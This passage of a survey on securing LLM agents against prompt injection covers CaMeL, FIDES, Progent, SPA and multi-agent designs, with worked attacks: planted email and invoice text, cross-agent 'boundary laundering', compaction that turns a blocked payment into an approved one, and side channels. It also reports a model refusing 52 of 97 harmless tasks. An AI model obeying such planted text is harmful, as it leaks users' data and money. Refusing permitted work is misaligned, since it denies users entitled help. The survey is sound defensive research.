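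Relative security can miss large leaks as well. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and learn whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the number itself. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the outsider could have told any two possible numbers apart by guessing one of them. Yet one message has revealed what might have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rules out this leak.

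The proof assistant Isabelle has checked Dongol's theorems and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines and were written with the help of Claude Code. The examples test the definitions and do not reproduce whole products. The framework needs a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted data, so it does not cover agents like FIDES, whose model chooses every call as it goes.

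### LLMbda's theorem

LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents. A program can prompt a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that every LLMbda program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

The property is probabilistic because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The theorem therefore compares the probabilities of outcomes. The property is also termination-insensitive, meaning it does not rule out leaks from whether a program finishes. A program stops when it breaks a policy, so an attacker may learn something from a blocked run.

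Take two starting points that look the same to an observer, although the data hidden from that observer differs. Let μ and ν give the probability of each outcome the observer might see from the two starting points. Each may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem guarantees that μ and ν are compatible, meaning that some ω satisfies:

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, and the sum of all ω(q) is at most 1

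Roughly, unfinished runs must be able to account for any difference between an agent's answer probabilities under two secrets. Suppose that with one secret the agent answers "yes" 50% of the time and "no" 30%, and with another it gives each answer 40% of the time. Adding the larger figure for each answer gives 50% + 40% = 90%, which the theorem allows because it is no more than 100%. If the agent always answered "yes" with one secret and "no" with the other, the total would be 200%, which the theorem rules out. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical under both secrets.

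The same theorem covers integrity. If the hidden data is untrusted text, the text can affect only results that carry the untrusted label.

Code written by a model is hard to cover with a proof because nobody can inspect it before it runs. LLMbda runs such code under the label of the conversation that produced it, and everything the code computes receives at least that label. If the model has read a secret, everything its code produces is labelled secret. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about what the model writes.

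Garby and colleagues prove the theorem by defining a second way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label becomes too restrictive for the observer and substitutes an empty value. This version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities from both starting points. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, because it cannot get stuck in a part it skips. Its probabilities serve as the theorem's ω.

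A second theorem covers endorsement, in which a program deliberately relabels untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee, but the theorem shows that it cannot expose secrets. A third theorem shows that the interpreter produces outcomes with the probabilities given by the mathematical definition, provided the model's responses follow the assumed distribution. The guarantees therefore apply to the interpreter that calls the model. They do not yet extend to general interaction with outside tools, because the calculus treats all data sources as part of the program.

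### The criticism of CaMeL

CaMeL's planner writes a new program for each task, so a comparable theorem would have to cover every program its interpreter accepts. CaMeL has no such theorem, and Garby and colleagues use two leaks to show why this matters.

One comes from the gap described earlier: CaMeL updates labels only in the branch it runs. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. In outline, the program is:

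```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "hello")
```

If the balance is high, the program skips the fourth line, so `rich` keeps its public label and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends nothing, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives.

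LLMbda avoids the problem by stopping a program if a branch that depends on a secret would change the conversation, which counts as public state in LLMbda. Whether the program stops can still reveal one bit about the secret.

The other leak comes from retries. When a CaMeL program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter calls the planner to write a new one. Whether a policy blocked the program may depend on a secret, and the labels from one attempt don't carry over to the next. A loop that kept adapting its program could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. LLMbda's test agent, Randori, avoids this by debugging its plan on simulated data before running it on the real data.

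An attacker who can only plant text cannot write these programs, because CaMeL's planner works before the agent reads anything untrusted. The planner would have to produce the leaking code by mistake or be compromised. Tagged Branch is easier to exploit because the plan is ordinary and the attacker only has to corrupt an answer. Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode but not its strict mode, which is designed to close this channel by labelling values according to the conditions that control them. Garby and colleagues also found a more direct fault: inserting an untrusted value into a string made it trusted.

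CaMeL's designers had already conceded part of the criticism. They called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work, acknowledged the problem with the retry loop, and tried to limit it by censoring error messages. A different group, Nikolaou and colleagues, developed CaMeLoT, the extension that checks plans before they run. They present it as one possible answer to CaMeL's lack of formality, but it leaves confidentiality to CaMeL's run-time checks, so it does not supply the missing noninterference theorem.

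### The two attacks that succeeded

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, pairing each with nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, and two attacks succeeded in the 1,296 runs.

Both involved GPT-5.2 and the same pair of user task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner can include endorsements in its plan, and here it endorsed the contents of the file, so the payment passed the check. Without the endorsement, the software would have blocked the attacker's payment, but also a genuine one. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model.

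The other 1,294 runs are weaker evidence for the labels than they may seem. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. Only the remaining 47 pairs tested the labels, and Randori resisted the attack in 421 of their 423 runs. Repeated runs of one pair are not independent, so even a model that resisted every attack in its 141 runs has a 95% confidence interval for its resistance rate that extends down to 92.4%.

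### The fence theorem

Dongol's main positive result concerns a simple defence called a fence, which withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted data. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, and text planted in the email makes it request a page from the attacker's server at an address that contains the account number. A fence withdraws the tool for fetching pages when the agent reads the email, so the monitor denies the request and the attacker sees nothing.

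The theorem shows that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection can call. The monitor then denies every injected call without the attacker noticing, so the agent's visible behaviour matches that of a reference agent that waited. This also gives the stricter, uniform version of relative security.

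The theorem has several conditions:

- Each injection makes a single tool call. If an injection can run a longer program, it might overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, and the leak would then come from a call the fence allows. Discarding the injected program's changes prevents this, provided that the fence also covers reads.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The theorem does not cover a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.
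- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not obey injections forever without returning to the plan.

The monitor must also withdraw tools early enough. If the agent reads a malicious email and then a secret before it loses its sending tool, the injection can make it send the secret. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret is still too late, because the agent may hold private data from an earlier session. Returning the tool with each new report is also risky, because the agent's conversation may still contain an old malicious email. A variant of the theorem allows the monitor to return tools when the agent starts a new session with the conversation cleared.

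Dongol applies the theorem to a simplified version of a reported attack on coding agents. A user asks an agent to look at the open issues in a public code repository, and an issue written by an attacker makes the agent publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. Withdrawing the pull-request tool blocks the attack, but it also blocks any fix that requires a pull request.

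### Safety, liveness and CaMeLoT

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Explicit secrecy, noninterference and relative security are like safety properties in that an agent that does nothing cannot violate them. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call satisfies relative security. Comparing an agent with the reference agent does not reveal that the monitor prevents useful work, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and fails at the same tasks.

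One of Dongol's examples comes close to this. In the plan, a quarantined model writes a reply based on private notes and an outsider's email, and CaMeL-style labels mark any reply as private. The agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the monitor blocks every reply, including honest ones.

CaMeLoT can check some liveness properties before a plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues write them in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. For an agent that handles security alerts, one rule is:

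AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve_incident ∨ escalate))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". Together, they can express the rule that whenever the agent opens an incident ticket, it must eventually resolve the incident or pass it to someone else. An ordinary CaMeL policy cannot naturally express this rule, because it examines one call at a time. CaMeLoT can also check safety rules, such as one that allows the agent to change a password only to a trusted value.

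Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for the alert-handling agent and, for each rule, an unsafe plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they chose rules that go beyond CaMeL's policies. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts available only at run time.

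CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, which helps catch plans that satisfy every security rule by leaving out the requested work. A language model proposes requirements from a fixed list of types, and ordinary code translates them into temporal logic. For example, if the user wants a password changed after any suspicious transaction, the plan must make it possible to change the password after the agent checks the transactions. The model identified exactly the right state-changing actions for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

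These checks apply to a simplified model of the plan. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and loops, treating every path as possible, and does not examine what happens inside a tool. Even when it proves that every path through a plan includes a call to resolve the incident, CaMeL may block that call at run time, or the tool may fail.

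## What the proofs take for granted

A theorem about a constrained agent applies only to deployments that meet its conditions. The user's request and the tool descriptions must be trustworthy, the planner must interpret the request correctly, and the tools must behave as described. The labels must be correct, the policy must match what the organisation wanted, and every flow of data must pass through the monitor. If any of these conditions fails, the enforcement can work as designed and still allow an attacker's action.

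### Requests, plans and tools

Constrained agents treat whatever the user types as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that an attacker can trick a user into pasting untrusted text into a request. The planner then reads that text as part of its instructions, and the software labels everything derived from it as trusted. Control-flow integrity still holds, but the attacker's text has influenced the plan it protects.

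Planners also read the name and description of every tool. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, consider an attacker who controls a third-party tool and words its description so that the planner chooses the tool or misuses it. Their system, SPA, writes the whole plan in advance, as CaMeL does, and has an optional mode that hides the real descriptions from the planner. In this mode, a model invents the tools the request seems to need, the planner plans with those, and a later step matches each one to an installed tool. With label checks off, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks when the planner saw the real descriptions and 14.1% when it did not, mainly because matching failed in about three quarters of runs. The tests used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, so the drop might be smaller with a stronger one.

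Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret users and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack. Relative security cannot reveal such a mistake in planning, because the reference agent runs the same plan. If the planner wrongly adds a step that sends Alice's calendar to a stranger, the reference agent sends it too, and the disclosure counts as intended. Dongol leaves the correctness of the planner outside the framework.

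The framework also assumes that a tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and that untrusted content arrives through separate reads. A search engine run by the attacker does not fit this model, because the attacker receives a query that may contain private data and can choose the results after seeing it. Girrens and Wang allow for tools whose code the attacker controls. SPA can run a tool in a container without network access, and it checks that each result has the declared format. A false account number in the right format passes that check, so the protection then depends on the label the deployer gave the tool's output.

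### What the monitor must control

Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployment must satisfy before the theorems apply to it.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan | The model runs the steps itself and skips one |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and every read of untrusted data passes through the monitor, which rules on them one by one | The agent has a browser that the monitor does not control |
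| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor allows the read | The content arrives before the monitor has withdrawn any tools |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message or log reveals the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
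| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A retrieval system brings old text back |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs | A "trusted" calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Software that checks and executes every call and fetch, as AgentDojo's does, satisfies the assumptions of complete mediation and mediated reads. Several of the other assumptions depend on parts of the product that a security team may not consider part of the agent, such as the window that displays replies.

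Even when a monitor controls every call, an agent can leak information through a side channel, meaning something other than the content of a message. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and each approval permits one message. An injection makes the agent try to send a private value before the planned reply. If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor refuses the injected call and later allows the planned one. If they match, it allows the injected call and refuses the planned one. The recipient gets the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier when the value matches. The agent is therefore relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, but insecure against one who also sees when each step happens.

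Dongol models that difference in steps but excludes other side channels. Girrens and Wang exclude side channels that arise below the software they trust. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels against their own system, one of which uses an error that the attacker can trigger. The designers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates.

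### Where labels and policies come from

FIDES uses the addresses on an email to infer who may read it. For the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that its attacks use. Deployers don't have a list of future attacks, so they have to derive labels from whatever the mail server, file store or website has recorded.

An email's header gives a sender and recipients. The sender's address is weak evidence of authorship unless the mail server has authenticated it, and even a genuine message from a colleague may quote a stranger. The recipients may not be the only people entitled to know the message's contents. A shared document has access settings and often an edit history, but a pasted paragraph appears in that history as the work of whoever pasted it. A web page offers little beyond its address, and the same page can contain both the publisher's article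 and readers' comments.

Narisetty and colleagues found that no system they surveyed fully specifies how these first labels are assigned. They expect deployments to fail on practical questions such as which header to believe or who supplied a given span of text. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Wrongly trusting data lets attacks through, and wrongly distrusting it blocks legitimate work. Automatic labelling is not yet a reliable substitute, since PACT makes mistakes about where arguments came from.

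The policy can be wrong even when every label is right. A rule that email may go only to trusted recipients doesn't cover calendar invitations, which also deliver text to outsiders. Girrens and Wang object that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. SPA applies one rule to all tools, but people still have to set how secret the data sent to each tool may be and how trusted its inputs must be. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that mistakes in these settings can make SPA reject safe plans or admit unsafe ones.

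### When a classifier supplies the facts

Files do not usually come with a record of whether they contain personal data, so a deployer may have to use a classifier to check. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) examines what a monitor can guarantee when such facts are uncertain.

The usual method is to pick a threshold and treat each of the classifier's answers as a yes or no. Suppose an agent tries to send a text based on two messages to an outside service, and the policy forbids this if either message refers to a confidential client. The classifier puts the chance at 45% for one message and 25% for the other. With a threshold of 50%, both messages count as safe and the monitor allows the call. But the chance that at least one of them refers to a confidential client is about 59% if the two are independent, and could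 be as high as 70% if they are not.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead carry the probabilities through each step of a run and block an action when the total risk reaches a limit. In their worked example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is:

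0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

Nothing guarantees independence. The tool may fail precisely on the kind of data that file A contains, and its failures may never coincide with a sensitive file B. The risk is then:

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3

A monitor that blocks at 30% would allow the message under the independence assumption and block it under the worst case. The two estimates can differ by much more. Suppose an agent runs a redaction tool twice on the same file, and the tool has a 10% chance of failing on a single run. If the failures were independent, the chance of both runs failing would be 1%. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk stays near 10%. Calculating the worst case exactly takes too long for a live monitor, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation and prove that it never underestimates the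 risk.

The guarantee then becomes a bound on the probability that an action breaks the policy, and the bound is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. Engineers measure those rates on examples with known answers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence the errors, either because the classifier reads only material that outsiders cannot write or because its developers have trained it to withstand certain alterations. This assumption is hard to accept when the classifier reads an attacker's text, because adaptive attacks have often fooled injection classifiers.

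### Agents that call other agents

Most of the proofs also assume the system is a single agent. But developers often use an orchestrator that splits a task among specialised agents and calls each one as a tool. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that individually secure agents can form an insecure system.

In their demonstration, the user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent can read the applicant database, and another can send Slack messages and emails. All three agents run CaMeL, and an attacker has planted text in the database. The planners of the orchestrator and the database agent never see this text, so they write the same programs they would have written without it. But the orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a plain-language request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the request as coming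 from its user, so its planner reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted data becoming trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They ran the agents without security policies, but policies inside the messaging agent would probably not have helped. Its planner had copied the applicants' details into the program as fixed text, and CaMeL treats text that the planner writes as trusted.

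The formal result covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent below the top has one parent, which it treats as its user. If such a system has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, the system lacks control-flow integrity, even if each of its agents has it. The proof assumes that agents are reasonably flexible. For any tool, some request must make the agent call it and return the result, and for any two tools, some request must make the agent call one and pass something based on its result to the other.

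If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, some request makes it read the untrusted data and then use that data to instruct the child. If it has only a parent, the parent can call it once to get the data and again with an instruction that includes the data. Either way, untrusted data influences an agent's plan. This shows that some request exposes the system, not that every request does. Running CaMeL on each agent still stops attacks that depend on changing the plan of the agent that reads the data. One such attack uses public data to make a database agent query a private database, and it failed in all five trials.

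The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables:

```
messaging_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The receiving planner reads the instruction and writes a program that fetches the variable when it runs, so the planner never sees the summary. The interpreter enforces two rules. The instruction must not depend on the output of any tool, and variables keep their labels when they pass between agents. The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity, because every planner then works only from trusted text and the separate plans combine into one. Keeping the labels lets a deployer apply policies across the whole system. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs.

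Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the labelling gap in CaMeL's interpreter. A value that depends on an untrusted condition can keep a trusted label, so it might end up in an instruction. Multi-CaMeL avoids CaMeL's other known leak because it does not retry failed programs. The design does not yet cover agents that share memory or message each other outside the tree.

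To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo environment among two to four agents under an orchestrator. Over 949 attacked runs for each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% amounts to about nine runs out of 4,745, all with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and all cases of boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL. The attacks were a fixed set that wasn't designed to cross between agents, so the main support for multi-CaMeL is the argument about its interpreter.

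The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when not under attack. AssetOpsBench is a separate benchmark of multi-step tasks for managing industrial equipment.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
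| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, possibly because it associated the environment with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either individual CaMeL or multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra loss in task completion from multi-CaMeL as modest and find that the total loss tends to shrink as models improve. "Modest" fits Fable 5, which had no extra loss on these 45 tasks, better than it fits the other models. On MultiAgentDojo, moving from individual CaMeL to multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 7 points for GPT-5.5, 13 for GPT-4.1 and about 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the margins of error are wide. Most failures under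 both versions occurred because the planner had to finalize its program before seeing any data.

### Memory between requests

An agent that keeps data from earlier requests has a similar boundary between one request and the next. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and some planted text. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the software shows the stored invoice to the planner, the planted text can change Tuesday's plan. Hiding the invoice completely would prevent this, but the planner would then have no record of the invoice it had to pay.

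SPA stores the value, the label and a description of each result separately, and shows the planner only the description. The description gives the result's format, what it represents, why an earlier plan needed it and which request produced it. The planner wrote the explanatory parts before the value existed, so the attacker's text cannot affect them. When a later plan retrieves the value, it keeps its original label. SPA checks the labels throughout the plan before running any tool, and ends the request if it rejects the plan. The planner therefore cannot revise its plan in response to a refusal, which prevents the kind of retry loop that leaks information in CaMeL.

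For the tests, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a series of two to five requests. With label checks on, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on the original tasks and 0.2% on the split ones. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original tasks, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the split ones. When SPA rejected a plan, it was usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted inputs. A plan to pay an invoice would do this even if the invoice were genuine.

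These attack rates are weak evidence about the labels, because without them the rates were already only 0.4% and 0.3%. With the checks on, the benchmark also counted two runs on the split tasks as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan, and these appear to account for the whole 0.2%. The attacks also don't test memory very hard, since the attack success rate rose only to 0.6% when Girrens and Wang turned the checks off and showed stored values directly to the planner. They concede that the benchmark barely tests delayed attacks. The tests are better evidence on whether descriptions are enough to plan with. With label checks on, when the planner needed an earlier result and that result existed, it retrieved it 89.9% of the time.

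### Conversations that the software compresses

When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the software around the agent has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In all of them, the software inserted the summary as the latest user message.

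Progent derives its permissions from the latest user message, normally once per session. Fei and colleagues had it update them for every request, because an agent with permissions fixed at the start completed only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 of 60 when they were updated. In one example, a user asks how much they spent in March, and a transaction record contains planted text telling the agent to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question does not require one. When the conversation is compacted, however, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then treats this as the user's request and writes a rule permitting that transfer. With a small model as both agent and summariser, attackers reached their goal after compaction in 31 of 100 cases under Progent and 33 of 100 with no defence.

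Stronger summarisers flagged planted instructions but missed planted data. Two newer OpenAI models flagged the instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account, address or link. Fei and colleagues then replaced the instructions with plain information. The user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, planted by the attacker, gives a different account number. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Rules derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

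Fei and colleagues prove that a better summariser cannot solve this in general. Consider any authoriser that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Let *P*_L and *P*_A be the distributions of everything it reads in the two cases. Then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

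TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If the attacker's notice looks exactly like the landlord's, the distance is zero, and the authoriser must accept forged accounts as often as genuine ones. Planted instructions are easier to catch because genuine notices rarely contain anything like them.

The repair attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged at compaction. Before Progent writes new rules, a gate checks that every user message is present, unaltered and in order. Progent reads only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. If a check fails, Progent permits nothing, so an attacker can block the agent but cannot influence its permissions. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes in which the agent read the summary.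 In the rent example, a newer agent made 34 attempts to pay the attacker, and the gate's rules blocked them all.

The gate's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot reach the secret keys and nobody but the user can write to the user's channel. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the gate cannot distinguish a forged notice from a genuine one. Someone would have to authenticate the notice's source, for example with a digital signature. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions but have not yet built it into a product.

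CaMeL resisted compaction better than Progent because it attaches authority to individual values, but it still completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking cases. On October 15, 2026, OpenAI changed the component that reviews Codex's actions so that it attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a stored summary to include a request the user never made, the old version approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the new one approved none.

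### Attackers who know the defence

Compaction defeated Progent because Progent derived its rules from the wrong text, though it enforced them correctly. Attacks on the checker itself have been less successful. Narisetty and colleagues targeted the model that writes Progent's rules with an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a step the user had already authorised. It succeeded less often than the ordinary attack, but they suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack's weakness may explain the low success rate as much as Progent's defence does. Progent's developers had reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks. Fei and colleagues also cite AutoDojo, an adaptive evaluation in which defences outside the model were the most robust.

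Narisetty and colleagues have proposed a common protocol for adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the whole policy and may try to falsify labels, persuade the user to approve an action, or probe for side channels. They also want to know whether an attacker can succeed using only actions the policy permits, but they did not test this.

Fei and colleagues used a broader set of attacks on the gate than Progent faced in that test. They tampered with the stored conversation in eight ways, such as replaying, reordering or omitting messages, and tried each on 76 transcripts. In all 608 trials, Progent received either the user's exact messages or nothing. They also built a simpler filter, modelled on OpenAI's change to Codex, that ignores summaries and accepts all other user messages. It matched the gate as long as the conversation stayed inside one program. When the conversation passed through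 a file that the agent could write to, the attacker replayed old messages and the filter accepted them as new requests from the user.

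## Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Even a deployment that meets all of these conditions will refuse some honest requests. If the rules forbid an agent from acting on what strangers write, it cannot carry out a request whose next step appears only in a stranger's email. The FIDES paper defines this limit precisely, but researchers disagree about how many useful tasks it rules out.

### Data dependence and realisability

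Costa and colleagues define a task as a triple, t = (q, T, D), where *q* is the user's request, *T* is the list of tools, and *D* is the set of datastores, such as different mailboxes, that the agent might start from. For each datastore *d*, ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task, each ending with the agent's answer to the user. Queries to the language model do not count as actions, because they change nothing outside the agent.

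The same instruction can describe different tasks. "Answer Bob's email" is a different task if Bob only ever asks for the office address than if he might ask for anything.

A task is data-independent if a single sequence works for every datastore:

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all d in D

A task is data-dependent if someone who knew the request and the tools but had never seen the mailbox could not write down the right tool calls and the right answer in advance.

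Costa and colleagues classify "send my top three emails to this person on Slack" as data-independent, although the text of the message differs from mailbox to mailbox. This classification is correct only if the argument of the call is the name of a variable, not its contents. But in the formal model the planner replaces variable names with their contents before it issues a call, so the formula, taken literally, would make forwarding an email data-dependent. The classification below follows the looser reading.

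Realisability concerns a particular planner. A planner 𝒫 realises a task under a model ℳ if:

for all d in D:  run(𝒫, ℳ, d) ∈ ⟦t⟧(d)

The agent must complete the task whatever the datastore contains, so success on most mailboxes is not enough. Costa and colleagues sometimes ask only whether the planner could succeed with some possible model, which separates the limits of a design from the mistakes of today's models. A planner that can pass variables around but cannot open them or query a quarantined model can complete only data-independent tasks, even with a perfect model.

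Neither definition depends on whether the data is trusted. The task "Remind my team if my first meeting is before nine" is data-dependent, but the planner can read the calendar if only the user can write to it. The difficulty arises when untrusted data determines the next step.

### The exclusion argument

*APEX* (2026), which proposes checks at the moment an agent acts, observes that designs that isolate the planner cannot express a task whose plan depends on what the agent reads. Suppose two mailboxes differ only in one email from an outsider, who asks for a meeting in the first and for a copy of a contract in the second. If the planner's consequential actions can depend only on trusted data, which is the same in both mailboxes, the agent does the same thing in both and so fails the task in at least one.

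The conclusion needs four premises, and each known way around it denies one of them.

| Premise | How to escape it |
|---|---|
| Untrusted data determines the right consequential action | Establish that the source is trusted, or have the user name the action |
| The plan does not already contain the right action for each case | Write a longer plan with a branch for each possibility |
| The planner may not see untrusted data, or may take no consequential action once it has | Show the planner only short answers from a fixed list, relabel selected data as trusted, or ask the user to approve the action |
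| The agent must succeed whatever the data contains | Accept an agent that sometimes guesses or gives up |

Whether an agent can safely act on what it reads often depends on whether the source is trusted. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for general-purpose assistants, a user asks an agent to make the bank transfer they emailed Alice about. The user wrote the email that contains the details, so if the mail server reliably separates sent mail from received mail, the agent can treat those details as the user's own words.

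Guessing also works surprisingly often. In the FIDES tests, a planner that could not open variables had to find the price of a New Year's gift in a list of payments. It could not read the descriptions, but only one payment had gone out on 1 January, so it reported that amount and passed. Costa and colleagues regard such successes as unreliable.

Some requests leave an agent with no safe rule to follow, even if it could read everything. *Trident* (2026), which describes a constrained agent built from three language models, grades requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to outside content. A request to finish the catering tasks in Jane's email specifies the sender and the subject but leaves the actions open. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and no policy can always distinguish what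 the user intended from what an attacker added, because a forged request may match a genuine one word for word, as with the landlord's notice.

Filters that look for suspicious wording do not help much here. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two injection classifiers on 8,400 emails. Each email had two versions that differed in one clause, and only one version asserted authority. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

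### Five requests under a strict rule

Suppose a rule allows a consequential action only if the planner chose it before seeing anything untrusted, but lets untrusted text fill in the action's arguments. This rule affects the following requests very differently.

Open-ended web research is possible with a longer plan. Each search depends on what the last page contained, but the planner can write a loop in advance that runs up to perhaps ten times. On each pass, a quarantined model proposes the next query, the search tool runs it, and the program adds the result to its notes. The pages can influence what the agent searches for and what it reports, but they cannot make it use any other tool. Under FIDES, the planner can read the pages itself, provided it takes no consequential action afterwards. The plan is harder to allow if the agent also holds private files, because a search sends text to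 an outside server.

Paying a bill from a file is also possible with a longer plan. The request determines which tool to call, and a quarantined model can extract the account and the amount. If the policy also requires a trusted recipient, someone must relax the policy or supply the account from another source. *Trident* takes the account from the company's own vendor records, so a forged bill can at most redirect the payment to another vendor on file. A request to "follow the instructions in this file" doesn't determine the tool, because the instructions may call for any tool. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks take this form, including one that schedules a payment and one that changes the user's details. FIDES blocked most of the actions that such files called for, and Costa and colleagues count the resulting task failures as intended.

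A to-do list needs no special treatment if only the user can write to it, but the agent needs a relaxed rule if colleagues can add items. A quarantined model could match each item to a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, and pass only the matching action to the planner. Items that match none of the actions would remain undone.

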